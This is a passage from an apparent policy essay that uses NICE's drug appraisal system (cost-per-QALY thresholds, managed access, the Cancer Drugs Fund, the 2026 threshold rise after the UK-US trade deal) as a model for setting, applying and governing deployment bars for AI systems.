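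NICE can afford its exceptions for very rare diseases because the number of people with each disease limits the total cost. Cerliponase alfa costs over £500,000 per patient a year, so treating 50 patients would cost more than £25 million a year. That is a lot for 50 people but a tiny part of the NHS budget.

The harm from an AI system has no such natural limit. Suppose the regulator in the earlier example, which allows health chatbots to cause 10 serious injuries a year per million users, allows the translation app 100 per million. With 5,000 users, we would expect one injury every two years. If the developer adds more languages and the app grows to five million users, the same rate means 500 injuries a year, ten times what the normal bar would allow.

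An exception for a small group must therefore apply only while the system stays within that group. A regulator could require the developer to run the system on its own servers, check who is using it, report the number of users and apply again before exceeding a set limit. The regulator could also follow NICE's way of counting patients and count everyone who could use the system, not just the intended users. A model whose weights anyone can download would then never qualify for the exception.

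A fixed limit on users would create the same kind of boundary as NICE's 300 patients. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the total number of injuries allowed each year instead. In the example, it would allow the app half an injury a year, which is 100 per million at 5,000 users, 25 per million at 20,000 and 10 per million at 50,000, where the normal bar starts to apply. One extra user would then barely change the permitted rate. But the developer could still gain by splitting the app into two products, each allowed half an injury a year, so the regulator would have to count closely related products together.

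Even strict containment only works for harms that grow with the number of users. If a program helps 300 virologists design viruses, one of them could still start a pandemic with it. The size of that risk depends little on the number of users, so a regulator shouldn't lower the bar because few people use the program.

### Choosing the label

Tiers give developers a reason to argue about which tier their products belong in. Drug companies want to get into the HST route, whereas AI developers usually want to stay out of the strictest category, and the EU's AI Act gives them considerable room to do so.

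A provider can decide that a system in one of the Act's high-risk areas, such as hiring or education, is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. For example, a system may qualify because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns or helps prepare for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

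A program that marks exams is high-risk if it gives students their marks. If a teacher marks the exams first and the program only points out marks that look inconsistent, the provider can claim the exemption. The software might be almost identical. A busy teacher could also enter rough marks and accept every correction, and then the program would be marking the exams.

The provider has to document its reasoning before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask. The authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it chose the wrong label to avoid the rules, but the provider doesn't need their agreement to the label in advance. In the HST route, NICE's board decides which category a drug belongs in and publishes its reasons, so a company can't qualify just by declaring that its drug has 300 patients.

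The Act also relies heavily on the provider's stated purpose. A general chatbot does not count as a high-risk hiring system if the provider's terms forbid using it to select job applicants. An employer that uses it for hiring anyway takes on the provider's legal duties, but may know little about how the model works and be unable to test it properly.

It is too early to tell how many providers will use the exemption, because the duties they would avoid don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Checking every label in advance would be slow, since far more AI systems than rare-disease drugs reach the market each year. A regulator could instead take a random sample of exempt systems and compare how customers use them with what their providers claimed.

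## Provisional approval when need is urgent or evidence is thin

NICE does not give treatments extra weight for urgency. The end-of-life criteria came closest to doing so, but the severity modifier that replaced them measures how much health patients will lose, not how quickly they will lose it. Instead, NICE deals with urgency by accepting weaker evidence for some treatments, and it can let the NHS use a promising medicine for a few years while doctors collect the missing data.

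AI developers face a similar choice. A model that finds flaws in software could help hospitals protect their networks, but hospitals go without that help while the developer tests the model further.

### Accepting weaker evidence

A NICE committee is normally more cautious about a treatment when it is less sure of the evidence, but NICE lets it accept more uncertainty where good evidence is particularly hard to collect. NICE names three such cases: rare diseases, treatments used mainly for children, and innovative and complex technologies. The committee first has to consider how the disease or technology makes evidence hard to get, and it should still be wary if the company could reasonably have run a better study. For example, a trial with 40 patients may be the best anyone can do if a disease affects 100 people, but a company could recruit more patients if it affected 100,000.

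This flexibility lets a committee accept more uncertainty, but it doesn't raise the limit on cost per QALY. Suppose a drug's most likely ICER is £33,000 per QALY, but the true figure could be anywhere from £20,000 to £60,000. A committee might accept that range for a children's drug and reject an adult drug with the same figures.

NICE also wants committees to be more certain when a decision will have a large effect on NHS resources, and to consider what would happen to patients and the NHS if they were wrong. An AI regulator would need to copy these safeguards too. Almost every new AI model is innovative and complex, so a regulator that copied only NICE's flexibility on evidence would ask for the least evidence about the most powerful systems. Developers could also often collect better evidence by delaying release, which is not the kind of difficulty NICE has in mind.

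### How managed access works

Managed access is NICE's main form of provisional approval for medicines. It has six parts:

1. The committee can't recommend the medicine for routine use, but thinks it could plausibly be cost-effective at the price on offer.
2. The committee names the uncertainties that prevent a recommendation, and new data must be able to reduce them.
3. The data must come from trials or NHS patients within five years, without an undue burden on the people who collect it.
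4. The company accepts a temporary price, which reduces the NHS's risk.
5. The NHS pays from dedicated funds, not its routine budget.
6. NICE appraises the medicine again at the end. It can't grant a second period of managed access, so it has to decide whether the NHS should offer the medicine routinely. If the answer is no, new patients can't get it.

Suppose a cancer drug costs an extra £14,000, and most of the patients in its trial were still alive when the company reported the results. The drug might add 0.8 QALYs, for an ICER of £17,500, or only 0.2 QALYs, for an ICER of £70,000. Following the same patients for another three years would narrow the range. *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025) found that immature survival data like this is the most common uncertainty in appraisals of cancer drugs.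 The next most common is the lack of a comparison with the right alternative treatment, which longer follow-up does little to resolve.

NICE, NHS England and the company monitor the data collection together, and NICE can end the arrangement early if the company doesn't keep its commitments or if new data has already undermined the case for the drug. The dedicated funds provide £340 million a year for cancer medicines and another £340 million for other medicines (Farmer, Barnish and colleagues, 2023, *An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience*). If NICE then rejects a drug, the company has to pay for the continuing treatment of patients who started it during the managed access period. Drug companies dislike this rule, but it lets a committee reject a drug without taking treatment away from patients already receiving it.

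NICE doesn't count a medicine in managed access as established practice, so it doesn't normally compare later drugs against that medicine. A similar rule for AI would prevent a company from citing a rival's provisional release as proof that a dangerous ability is already on the market.

### What the first Cancer Drugs Fund bought

The Cancer Drugs Fund pays for cancer medicines, but it began with a different purpose. The government set it up in October 2010 to pay for cancer drugs that the NHS didn't routinely provide, including drugs NICE had rejected. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015) found that the Fund had approved 74,380 patients by March 2015, at a cost of £968 million. In the last two of those years, 51% of patients received drugs that NICE had appraised and not recommended. Annual spending more than doubled over the same two years to £416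 million, which was 48% over the final year's budget. This left the NHS with less money for other services.

*Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) examined the 47 uses of 29 drugs that the fund covered in January 2015. Eighteen of the 47 had evidence of a statistically significant gain in survival, and the median gain was 3.1 months. A drug can help patients without extending their lives, so the researchers also applied two scales of clinical benefit from professional societies of cancer doctors. Twenty-three of the 47 uses passed on the American scale and nine on the European one. The researchers concluded that the fund had "not delivered meaningful value to patients or society".

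The fund spent about £13,000 for each patient it approved. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, each patient needed to gain 0.87 QALYs, or more than ten months in full health, to make up for what other patients lost. At £30,000 per QALY, the figure is still more than five months. This calculation ignores the cost of the treatment patients would otherwise have had, and one use on the list did extend life by 15.7 months. But the drugs that extended life at all typically did so by three months, which is well short of either figure.

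Nobody can say how the fund's patients did, because hospitals didn't have to submit data on them until April 2014, and only 7% of the 2014–15 records included an outcome summary. In 2015 the fund stopped paying for 24 of the 47 uses. In 18 of these cases it relied on evidence that predated the fund, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *England's Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value'* (2017). The fund had therefore been paying for these uses despite existing evidence against them, rather than while waiting for better data.

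The Cancer Drugs Fund achieved its immediate aim of improving access to cancer drugs, according to the National Audit Office. In 2014–15 it supported almost one in five patients starting a new chemotherapy treatment. It closed in March 2016 because the NHS could no longer afford it. A new version opened that July and works through managed access. NICE appraises every newly licensed cancer drug first, and the fund no longer pays for drugs that NICE has rejected.

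### Whether the new fund answers its questions

NICE recommended 23 of the 24 drugs from the new fund that it re-appraised between February 2022 and March 2025, according to *Bridging the Uncertainty*, by the consultants Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa. The median time from entering the fund to routine funding was 43.6 months.

The approval rate looks less impressive because many uncertainties remained when NICE reappraised a sample of the drugs. In *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, Okediji, Austin and colleagues at NICE examined a random sample of 12 drugs with 30 named uncertainties between them. By the second appraisal, new evidence had resolved 11, partly resolved five and left 14 unresolved. These results are preliminary and the sample is small, but NICE is now reviewing its managed access programme.

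It isn't clear why NICE approves so many drugs when so much remains uncertain. NICE recommends 91% of everything it evaluates, so approving 23 of these 24 drugs is not extraordinary, although committees had previously found them too uncertain to recommend. Some companies may have cut their prices, which outsiders can't check because the final prices are confidential. Committees may also find it hard to refuse a drug that hospitals have already built a service around. Farmer and colleagues interviewed officials, doctors, patients and company representatives, some of whom thought that NICE had sometimes used managed access to put off a rejection, even when more data was unlikely to help. The committee chairs denied that the prospect of withdrawing a drug biased them.

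The NHS records how long patients in the fund live and stay on treatment, but NICE committees rarely see an ICER based on these records, as Claire, Adam and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access*. Analysts recalculated the ICERs for 11 appraisals with NHS data, in which survival was typically shorter than in the trials. One ICER tripled, and in 5 of the appraisals the new figure would probably have influenced the committee. The analysts looked for cases in which NHS results seemed to differ from the trials, so the proportion among all drugs is probably lower.

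### AI products in health care

NICE already gives provisional approval to AI. Its manual for devices, tests and software, which it calls "HealthTech" (NICE (2025)), includes an early-use route for products with limited evidence. The committee asks whether a product could plausibly meet a need that the NHS isn't meeting and be good value, and whether staff can manage the risks of using it. If so, hospitals may use it for a fixed period, normally up to three years, while the company arranges and funds the research.

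NICE contacts the company after six months, after a year and then annually. It can withdraw its approval at any time, for example if a safety problem emerges or the company isn't collecting the evidence. The company must tell NICE if the product changes enough to affect the research. For software that changes often, NICE can specify a level of performance that new versions must maintain.

In *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues counted 33 evaluations covering 236 digital products, some of which use AI. NICE used the early-use route for 28 of the 33. Of the 27 evaluations it had finished, 23 recommended at least conditional access to one or more products. The most common essential evidence gap was whether a product works better than normal care, or works for long enough.

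NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last updated in 2022, sorts products into three tiers. NHS buyers don't have to use it.

| Tier | What the product does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no measurable effect on individual patients' health | Software that manages non-clinical staffing |
| B | Helps people communicate, keep health diaries or learn about healthy living | A mood diary |
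| C | Informs or guides care, diagnoses a condition or treats it | Software that analyses scans of stroke patients |

The tiers set evidence requirements in proportion to the risk a product could pose to users. This makes them a better precedent for AI deployment bars than the severity modifier, which NICE doesn't yet apply to HealthTech. But a product's tier depends on its intended purpose, so the tiers have the same weakness as the EU's AI Act. A sleep app belongs in tier B if the company describes it as general advice, and in tier C if the company describes it as a treatment for insomnia.

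### Software that finds fractures

Doctors and nurses in urgent care often have to read an X-ray before a specialist can, and the specialist's report may take days or weeks. They miss a fracture, or diagnose it late, in around 3% to 10% of cases. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) considers five AI programs that might help.

NICE allowed hospitals to use four AI programs that help staff find fractures on X-rays. The approval lasts two years, until January 2027, while the companies collect more evidence. NICE restricted a fifth program, qMSK, to research because nobody had compared how well staff read X-rays with and without it. In a study of one of the four, BoneView, emergency doctors spotted 61% of fractures on their own and 74% with the program's help. A study of another, RBfracture, found an increase from 74% to 83%. Most of the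 studies found no increase in false alarms.

The BoneView result implies that the program would find another 130 of every 1,000 fractures. But if staff in ordinary practice miss no more than 10%, at most 100 are left to find. The benefit in a real hospital is therefore likely to be smaller, which is one reason to collect data there.

NICE estimated that the software would cost about £1 per scan. If one X-ray in four shows a fracture, using it on 4,000 X-rays would cost £4,000 and cover 1,000 fractures. If it found an extra 50 of those fractures, each extra one found would cost £80. A committee would still need to know how much harm a missed fracture does, and NICE asked the companies to find out.

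NICE judged the clinical risk to be low because a trained person still reads every X-ray and a specialist reviews it later. But it worried that staff might come to rely on the software and lose some of their skill, so it suggested that staff look at the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer. It also warned that the programs may be less accurate for some groups, such as people from ethnic minorities.

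These safeguards make provisional approval a fairly easy decision. If the software turns out to be useless, a hospital can switch it off and go back to what it did before. The hospital would lose its set-up costs and perhaps some of its staff's skill, but the specialists would have caught many of the mistakes while the software was in use.

### Starting with vetted users

OpenAI's staged release of Astra, its model with Critical cyber abilities, resembled managed access in some respects. There is a good case for giving defenders a model like this first, so they can use it to repair flaws before attackers have the same help in finding them.

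The length of this head start should depend on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. In the earlier example, they had time to fix another 100 serious flaws a month. If a new model helps them find 600 more, they will need six months to fix them all. If the company releases the model to everyone after two months, attackers can use it to find the 400 flaws that are still open. Wider release should therefore depend on how many flaws remain, not on a date. But if a rival is about to release a similar model to everyone, waiting achieves much less.

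Managed access also requires a question that the new data can answer. A trial with vetted defenders can show how much the model helps them, how often it makes damaging mistakes and how often its safeguards block legitimate work, but not what criminals would do with it, because vetting is meant to keep them out.

Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine points out that people in trials tend to be younger and have fewer other illnesses, so other patients probably benefit less than the trials suggest. But everyone in a trial has the disease, whereas vetting is meant to keep criminals out of a limited release. If 5,000 vetted defenders use a model for a year without incident, we learn almost nothing about how often criminals would misuse it. A company would need other evidence before a general release, such as results from skilled testers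 paid to get past the safeguards, though those tests have problems too.

Drug companies also know in advance what they have to show and by when, because a managed access agreement specifies the uncertainties, the data to be collected and the end date. NICE then judges the results, whereas OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards itself.

However, NICE's timetable would be too slow for AI models. The median drug in the study by Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa took more than three and a half years to reach routine funding, whereas OpenAI released an improved version of Astra after about two months. A provisional period for an AI model would have to last weeks or months, and the regulator would need a rule for new versions. It could adapt NICE's approach to software by setting a maximum instead of a minimum, so that an updated model kept its approval as long as its dangerous abilities stayed below a set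 level. Otherwise, the model would again be limited to vetted users.

### Whether a release can be undone

Provisional release makes sense only if the developer can limit who uses a system, monitor how they use it and withdraw access. Each of these gets harder as the number of users grows. Suppose criminals steal 1% of vetted accounts each year. We would expect one theft every two years with 50 accounts, but about one a week with 5,000, and access would then hardly be restricted.

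Monitoring has to be a condition of access from the first day. The original Cancer Drugs Fund covered more than 70,000 patients but wasted the chance to learn from them because hospitals could get the drugs without reporting the results. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can record how customers use it and cut off those who don't report back. It can see much less if customers run the model on their own machines, as a bank or an army might prefer.

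Withdrawing an AI model also has to work differently from withdrawing a drug. When NICE rejects a drug after managed access, existing patients can usually stay on it, because continuing their treatment mainly costs money. If an AI model turns out to be dangerous to other people, existing users have to lose access too. A hospital that relied on the model to protect its network would then be exposed, so the developer should have to provide a safer substitute, much as drug companies have to pay for continuing treatment.

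A regulator may be as reluctant as a NICE committee to take away something people rely on. To address this, provisional approval could expire automatically unless the evidence supports renewal. NICE does not grant a second period of managed access, which has a similar effect, although NICE still has to make the final decision.

Even when a developer cuts off access completely, it can't always undo the harm. A biased tenant-screening program stops rejecting people once the landlord loses access, but those already rejected may still need help. A criminal who has used a model to find a software flaw still knows about it after losing access, though defenders may be able to fix it. Someone who has learned how to grow a dangerous virus keeps that knowledge for life. Provisional release is therefore well suited to models whose main risk is discrimination or everyday errors, and less suited to those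 that could aid cyberattacks. It is a poor way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Provisional approval doesn't work for published model weights, because the developer can't limit who uses them, see what people do with them or get them back. In a milder case, NICE says its committee should be more confident of a product's value before allowing early use if hospitals would face large costs that they couldn't recover if the decision were reversed. By the same reasoning, an open-weight model should meet the full deployment bar before anyone can download it.

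The developer could offer the model on its own servers for a trial period before publishing the weights. But the trial would test the model with the developer's filters and monitoring in place, and the developer couldn't make anyone who later downloaded the weights keep those safeguards.

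## Who sets the number

NICE's standard threshold went up in April 2026 because of a trade deal. In December 2025 the British government agreed with the United States to pay more for new medicines, and in return British medicines and medical devices could enter the US tariff-free for three years. Ministers then gave themselves the legal power to change the threshold, which they did not have when the deal was made.

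NICE's committees still judge whether each drug is worth its price, but the health secretary can now decide how much a QALY may cost. AI developers, by contrast, set their own deployment bars and judge whether their own models meet them.

### The trade deal

Britain offered more than a higher threshold. According to *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026), the government promised to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% of GDP to at least 0.6% by 2036. It also cut the rebate that drug companies pay on the NHS's spending on branded medicines from 23% in 2025 to 14.5%.

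Drug companies had wanted a larger increase. Their trade association, the ABPI, had called for the threshold to double, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025). Some companies had threatened to withdraw investment from Britain.

NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines a year to the 70 or so it already recommends. The change also lets companies charge more for drugs that NICE would have recommended anyway. Suppose a drug adds half a QALY for each of 10,000 patients a year. It can cost up to £15,000 more per patient than current care at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, and up to £17,500 more at £35,000. If the company charges the maximum in both cases, the NHS pays an extra £25 million a year under the higher threshold for the same health benefit. If the NHS can produce a QALY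 elsewhere for £15,000, other patients lose almost 1,700 QALYs a year.

Early results suggest that companies have responded. *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?* found that 19.2% of appraisals after the change ended because companies failed to submit evidence, down from 24.2% in 2025, though the samples were small. In November 2026 the ABPI, the manufacturers' trade association, estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The patients who lose care to pay for this are much harder to count, and no similar association represents them.

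### How ministers got the power

Until 2026, only NICE's board could change the threshold. The board had to consult first and justify any change on the basis of NICE's legal duties, which concern health and social care, not export tariffs. When the government announced the new range on 1 December 2025, it therefore had no power to set the threshold itself.

Eight days later it opened a consultation on two changes to NICE's regulations. One would let ministers direct NICE on the threshold, and the other would remove NICE's duty to consult on changes that followed from such a direction. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises the 203 responses:

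- 76% opposed removing the duty to consult.
- 57% disagreed that the new power should cover only the standard threshold. This figure is easy to misread, because many of these people didn't want ministers to have the power at all, whereas some businesses wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods.
- 53% disagreed that the power should apply to all NICE guidance on health spending. Businesses overwhelmingly took the other side.

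The government went ahead with both changes but limited the power to technology appraisals and the HST route. It argued that NICE couldn't meaningfully consult on a number that elected ministers had already chosen. NICE can still consult on how to put a new threshold into practice, as it did in January 2026.

Parliament had little influence over the result. The government used a procedure under which regulations become law unless either House votes to reject them. According to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), a House of Lords committee complained on 17 March that it had too little information to understand the policy. The regulations took effect a week later. In April a joint committee reported that the regulations made "unusual or unexpected use" of the law that ministers had relied on. Members of both Houses proposed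 motions to stop the regulations, but these lapsed when the parliamentary session ended.

The New Statesman's *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (2026) criticises the government for publishing the text of the trade deal on the Thursday night before Easter, while Parliament was in recess. The regulations had by then been in force for nine days.

The government also did not publish an estimate of how much health other patients would lose. Its impact assessment for the regulations, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), contains no costs, on the grounds that the power would have no effect until ministers used it. This is technically correct, but ministers had already announced how they would use it. The department assessed the trade deal separately and, according to Cross and colleagues, had by July 2026 refused requests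 to publish the result.

Two campaign groups have started a legal challenge, described in Just Treatment and Global Justice Now's *Stop NHS drug price powergrab*. The chairs of six parliamentary committees have asked the National Audit Office to investigate the deal, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026).

### Whether ministers should decide

The government has a good argument for setting the threshold itself. The threshold helps determine how much of the NHS budget goes to new medicines rather than to nurses, operations or clinics, and in a tax-funded health service we normally expect elected politicians to make that kind of choice. The Department of Health and Social Care's consultation document, *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025), adds that the threshold affects economic growth and investment, which NICE has no remit to consider. NICE's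 chief executive, Samantha Roberts, agreed that the government should decide the level of health spending. Voters hadn't chosen the old range, which NICE had derived from its own past decisions.

However, this argument about who should choose the number doesn't support any particular number. The York team's central estimate was that the NHS loses one QALY elsewhere for about every £13,000 it diverts to a new treatment. Critics who preferred other assumptions put the figure between about £18,000 and £30,000. Neither side's figures support a range that extends to £35,000.

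OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* accepts that ministers should arguably have the new power to set the threshold, but questions whether any evidence supported the new range. It adds that ministers have no robust, transparent way to receive and review evidence before changing the threshold again. OHE receives funding from the industry, which wanted the change, so it had no obvious reason to be harsh about it.

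Ministers could have defended the change as a trade, in which NHS patients lose some health and the country avoids a damaging tariff. That might be reasonable if the tariff would do enough damage, but Britain's medical exports to the US are worth about £5 billion a year, and Cross and colleagues estimate that the deal will cost the NHS in England £8.8 billion a year by 2036. They also report that a US Supreme Court ruling has since reduced the threatened tariff from 100% to 10%, so the deal is worth much less to Britain than when ministers agreed to it, but the threshold hasn't come back down.

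Cross and colleagues put the total cost to the NHS in England at £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and estimate that 229,000 more people will die if the money comes out of other care. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that the government disputes such calculations and says the deal won't take essential funding from frontline services.

The figure of 229,000 deaths covers the whole deal, including the commitment to double the share of GDP spent on new medicines, so we can't attribute all of those deaths to the extra £5,000 per QALY. It also counts the health other patients lose without subtracting any health gained from the extra spending on medicines. And it relies on the same line of research as the York estimate, which Claxton led. Elsewhere, the paper calculates that £44 billion could prevent more than 287,000 deaths if the NHS spent it on existing services. The estimate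 is therefore rough even by the paper's own calculations, though ministers could publish a better one if they have it.

### What ministers can't decide

Ministers still can't tell NICE what to recommend. A health secretary who wanted the NHS to pay for cerliponase alfa, the Batten disease drug that NICE rejected in February 2026, could not order NICE to reverse its decision. The secretary could raise the threshold for very rare diseases, but the new limit would apply to every drug in the HST route, so using it to help one company would be very expensive. In its answers to questions about the change, NICE said it knew of no plans to alter that threshold.

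Several other safeguards protect individual decisions. The committees are independent and hear from patients, carers and doctors as well as the company. NICE publishes draft recommendations for comment and explains its final decisions. Companies and patient groups can appeal to a separate panel if they think NICE acted unfairly or its recommendation was unreasonable given the evidence.

These rules have a philosophical basis, which Charlton (2021) describes in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*. People disagree about whose health should come first, and no argument seems likely to settle it. In the 1990s Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed that people could still accept a decision as fair if the process met four conditions, and NICE adopted their approach:

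- **Publicity.** The decision and the reasons for it are public.
- **Relevance.** Fair-minded people would agree that the reasons bear on the question.
- **Appeal and revision.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it.
- **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

Charlton argues that NICE fails the first of these conditions. In 2020 NICE replaced its 2008 statement of "social value judgements" with a shorter set of principles. Charlton coded the text of both and found that the share about procedure had grown from 15% to 45%, while the share about the grounds for decisions had fallen from 50% to 32%. NICE had introduced the end-of-life criteria and the HST thresholds between the two documents, but the new principles barely explained them. A draft said that NICE accepts costs above its normal range for very rare diseases, but the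 final version referred only to "a different threshold".

NICE published its thresholds in its manuals, but readers couldn't find out why a dying patient's QALY should count for 1.7 times as much as someone else's. A fair procedure can't justify that weight, because a committee could follow every rule with a weight of 1.2 or 3. NICE has since replaced the end-of-life criteria and begun research into whether its severity weights fit public values, which partly answers the criticism. But the new standard threshold has the same problem, because the government has explained why it wanted a higher number but not why it chose this one.

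### Who sets the bar for AI

The system for medicines looks much better when we compare it with the one for AI:

| Decision | Medicines in England | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What limit applies | The health secretary can set it | The company sets it |
| How to measure the product against the limit | NICE decides, after consultation | The company decides |
| Whether the product meets the limit | An independent committee decides | The company decides |
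| What happens if someone objects | A separate panel hears appeals | The company can reconsider |

Outside testers can embarrass an AI company, as METR did when it questioned whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold, but they can't overrule it. The EU's code of practice also lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable. A company can even revise its bar while deciding whether to release a product. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework between its first warning about Astra and the model's release. By contrast, a drug company can't set NICE's threshold, appoint the committee or change the threshold during an appraisal.

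Koessler and colleagues think governments should eventually set the limit, because regulators are "the most legitimate actors" to do so. The British experience suggests splitting this job in two. Elected politicians should decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is a political question and they can be held accountable for it. They should have no more say in the technical question of whether a particular model exceeds the limit than they have in whether NICE recommends a drug such as cerliponase alfa.

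Some of the pressure for regulation comes from AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The law would let the government block risky training. It would also require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

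Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The concern is fair. A large developer can pay for evaluators and wait 90 days much more easily than a new competitor can, so strict rules might protect its market. The NICE threshold also shows that an industry can get a government to move a limit in its favour.

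However, drug companies asked for a looser limit on themselves, while Amodei is asking for a tighter one. We also can't judge whether a rule is good by a company's interest in it, so the rule's details are a better test. Capture is less likely if the duties apply only to developers of the most dangerous models and the government chooses the limit and the evaluators. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Anthropic's own framework became the legal standard.

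The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

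Drug companies could threaten to invest elsewhere because Britain was negotiating alone, and an AI company could make the same threat to any government that set a strict bar by itself. An international limit would weaken that threat. If twenty governments applied the same bar, the company would have fewer other countries to invest in.

The proposed principle that humans must always keep control of AI leaves open the hardest question, which is how small a chance of losing control is small enough. Nobody can prove that the chance is zero for an advanced system, so governments that take "always" literally can't approve one. The alternative is to set a maximum acceptable chance, and twenty governments could easily sign the principle but disagree completely about that number.

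### Asking the public

If the limit is a political choice, we might want to know what the public would choose. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). But a regulator can't derive a limit from these answers, because someone may be very concerned about a risk and still accept it for a large enough benefit.

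Researchers could adapt the trade-off questions they already use to study severe illness. For example, they could describe an AI system that would prevent 100 deaths a year through better diagnosis but raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, then ask for the largest increase people would accept. Someone who counts every death equally should accept up to 1 percentage point, because 1% of 10,000 is 100. Someone who accepts only 0.1 points treats each death in the attack as ten times as bad as a death from a missed diagnosis.

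The answers would probably vary a lot with the wording, as they do in studies of severe illness. Most people also find it hard to distinguish a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance, although the difference would matter greatly here.

A longer discussion might work better than a survey. Participants in NICE's public dialogue became more cautious about extra weight for severe illness once they understood that other patients would lose care. People might similarly become less willing to accept AI risk after learning about possible attacks, or more willing after learning which treatments a strict bar would delay. A panel should hear about both before anyone asks it for a number. It could then advise ministers, who would have to explain any decision to set a looser limit.

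### A published number is a target

Because NICE's threshold is public, economists could estimate within months what raising it would cost. Publishing it also gave the ABPI and American negotiators something definite to demand. The pressure will probably continue. Cross and colleagues report that the deal requires the government to set up a working group with the industry to make further changes by January 2029, and they quote the ABPI's chief executive calling the deal "only the first step".

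Lobbying over thresholds is lopsided. A drug company knows how much more it would earn if the threshold rose by £5,000 per QALY, while the patients who would lose care as a result don't know who they are. An AI developer can likewise calculate what it would earn by releasing a model three months earlier, but nobody can name the people who would be harmed by a looser bar for cyberattack risk.

Companies can lobby against a vague standard as well as a numerical one, but outsiders have more trouble noticing when lobbying weakens a vague one. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to reduce risk "sufficiently", so the company could give in to commercial pressure and accept more risk next year without changing the text. Suppose a regulator limits the added yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people to 0.1 percentage points, and a minister wants to raise the limit to 0.15. Anyone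 can work out that the change allows an extra 500 expected deaths a year, and can ask the minister what the country gets in return.

A government that publishes a number therefore needs rules for changing it. The rules for NICE's threshold are weak, since ministers can raise it without publishing their evidence or winning a vote. OHE recommends a predictable process with independent experts and a clear statement of what each change should achieve. For AI, I would also require an expiry date when the government loosens a bar for a temporary reason, such as competition from another country. Otherwise the looser bar may outlast its justification, as the higher threshold has outlasted most of the tariff threat.

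The rules should also make it harder to loosen a bar than to tighten one. If raising the NICE threshold turns out to be a mistake, ministers can lower it again, although the NHS will have overpaid for some drugs in the meantime. But a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model while an AI bar was loosened for just a month, and restoring the old bar would not undo the release. A regulator could therefore be allowed to tighten a bar immediately, while loosening one would first require a published assessment and a vote in the legislature.

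## When the risk falls on people who did not choose it

A medicine that NICE rejects remains legal. In December 2025 the MHRA licensed lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that is almost 100% effective at preventing HIV infection. In September 2026 NICE provisionally declined to recommend it, with a further decision due in November after feedback. Collins (2026), in *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, blames the price. The American list price is $28,000 a year, while generic manufacturers have promised to supply low-income countries for $40 a year.

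Charities fiercely criticised the decision, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE says no to Gilead's lenacapavir for HIV PrEP* (2026), but a private doctor can still prescribe a licensed drug to someone who can afford it. Other countries also separate public funding from permission to use a drug. The Spanish government refused to fund the Alzheimer's drug donanemab, but patients with a prescription can buy it themselves, according to Redacción Médica's *El tratamiento de Lilly para el alzhéimer, disponible por la vía privada*.

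Nobody can get around an AI deployment bar by paying privately, because the bar applies to the release. A private route would also make little sense for the most dangerous models. A patient who buys donanemab takes on the risk of its side effects, whereas a criminal who buys access to a hacking model puts other people at risk.

### Price cuts and safeguards

A drug company can turn a NICE rejection into an approval by charging less. If a drug adds half a QALY for an extra £25,000, its ICER is £50,000 per QALY. A discount of £7,500 lowers the ICER to £35,000, the top of the standard range, without changing the drug. The manufacturers of two Alzheimer's drugs, donanemab and lecanemab, confirmed that they were in talks about NHS use after NICE had rejected both drugs (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*).

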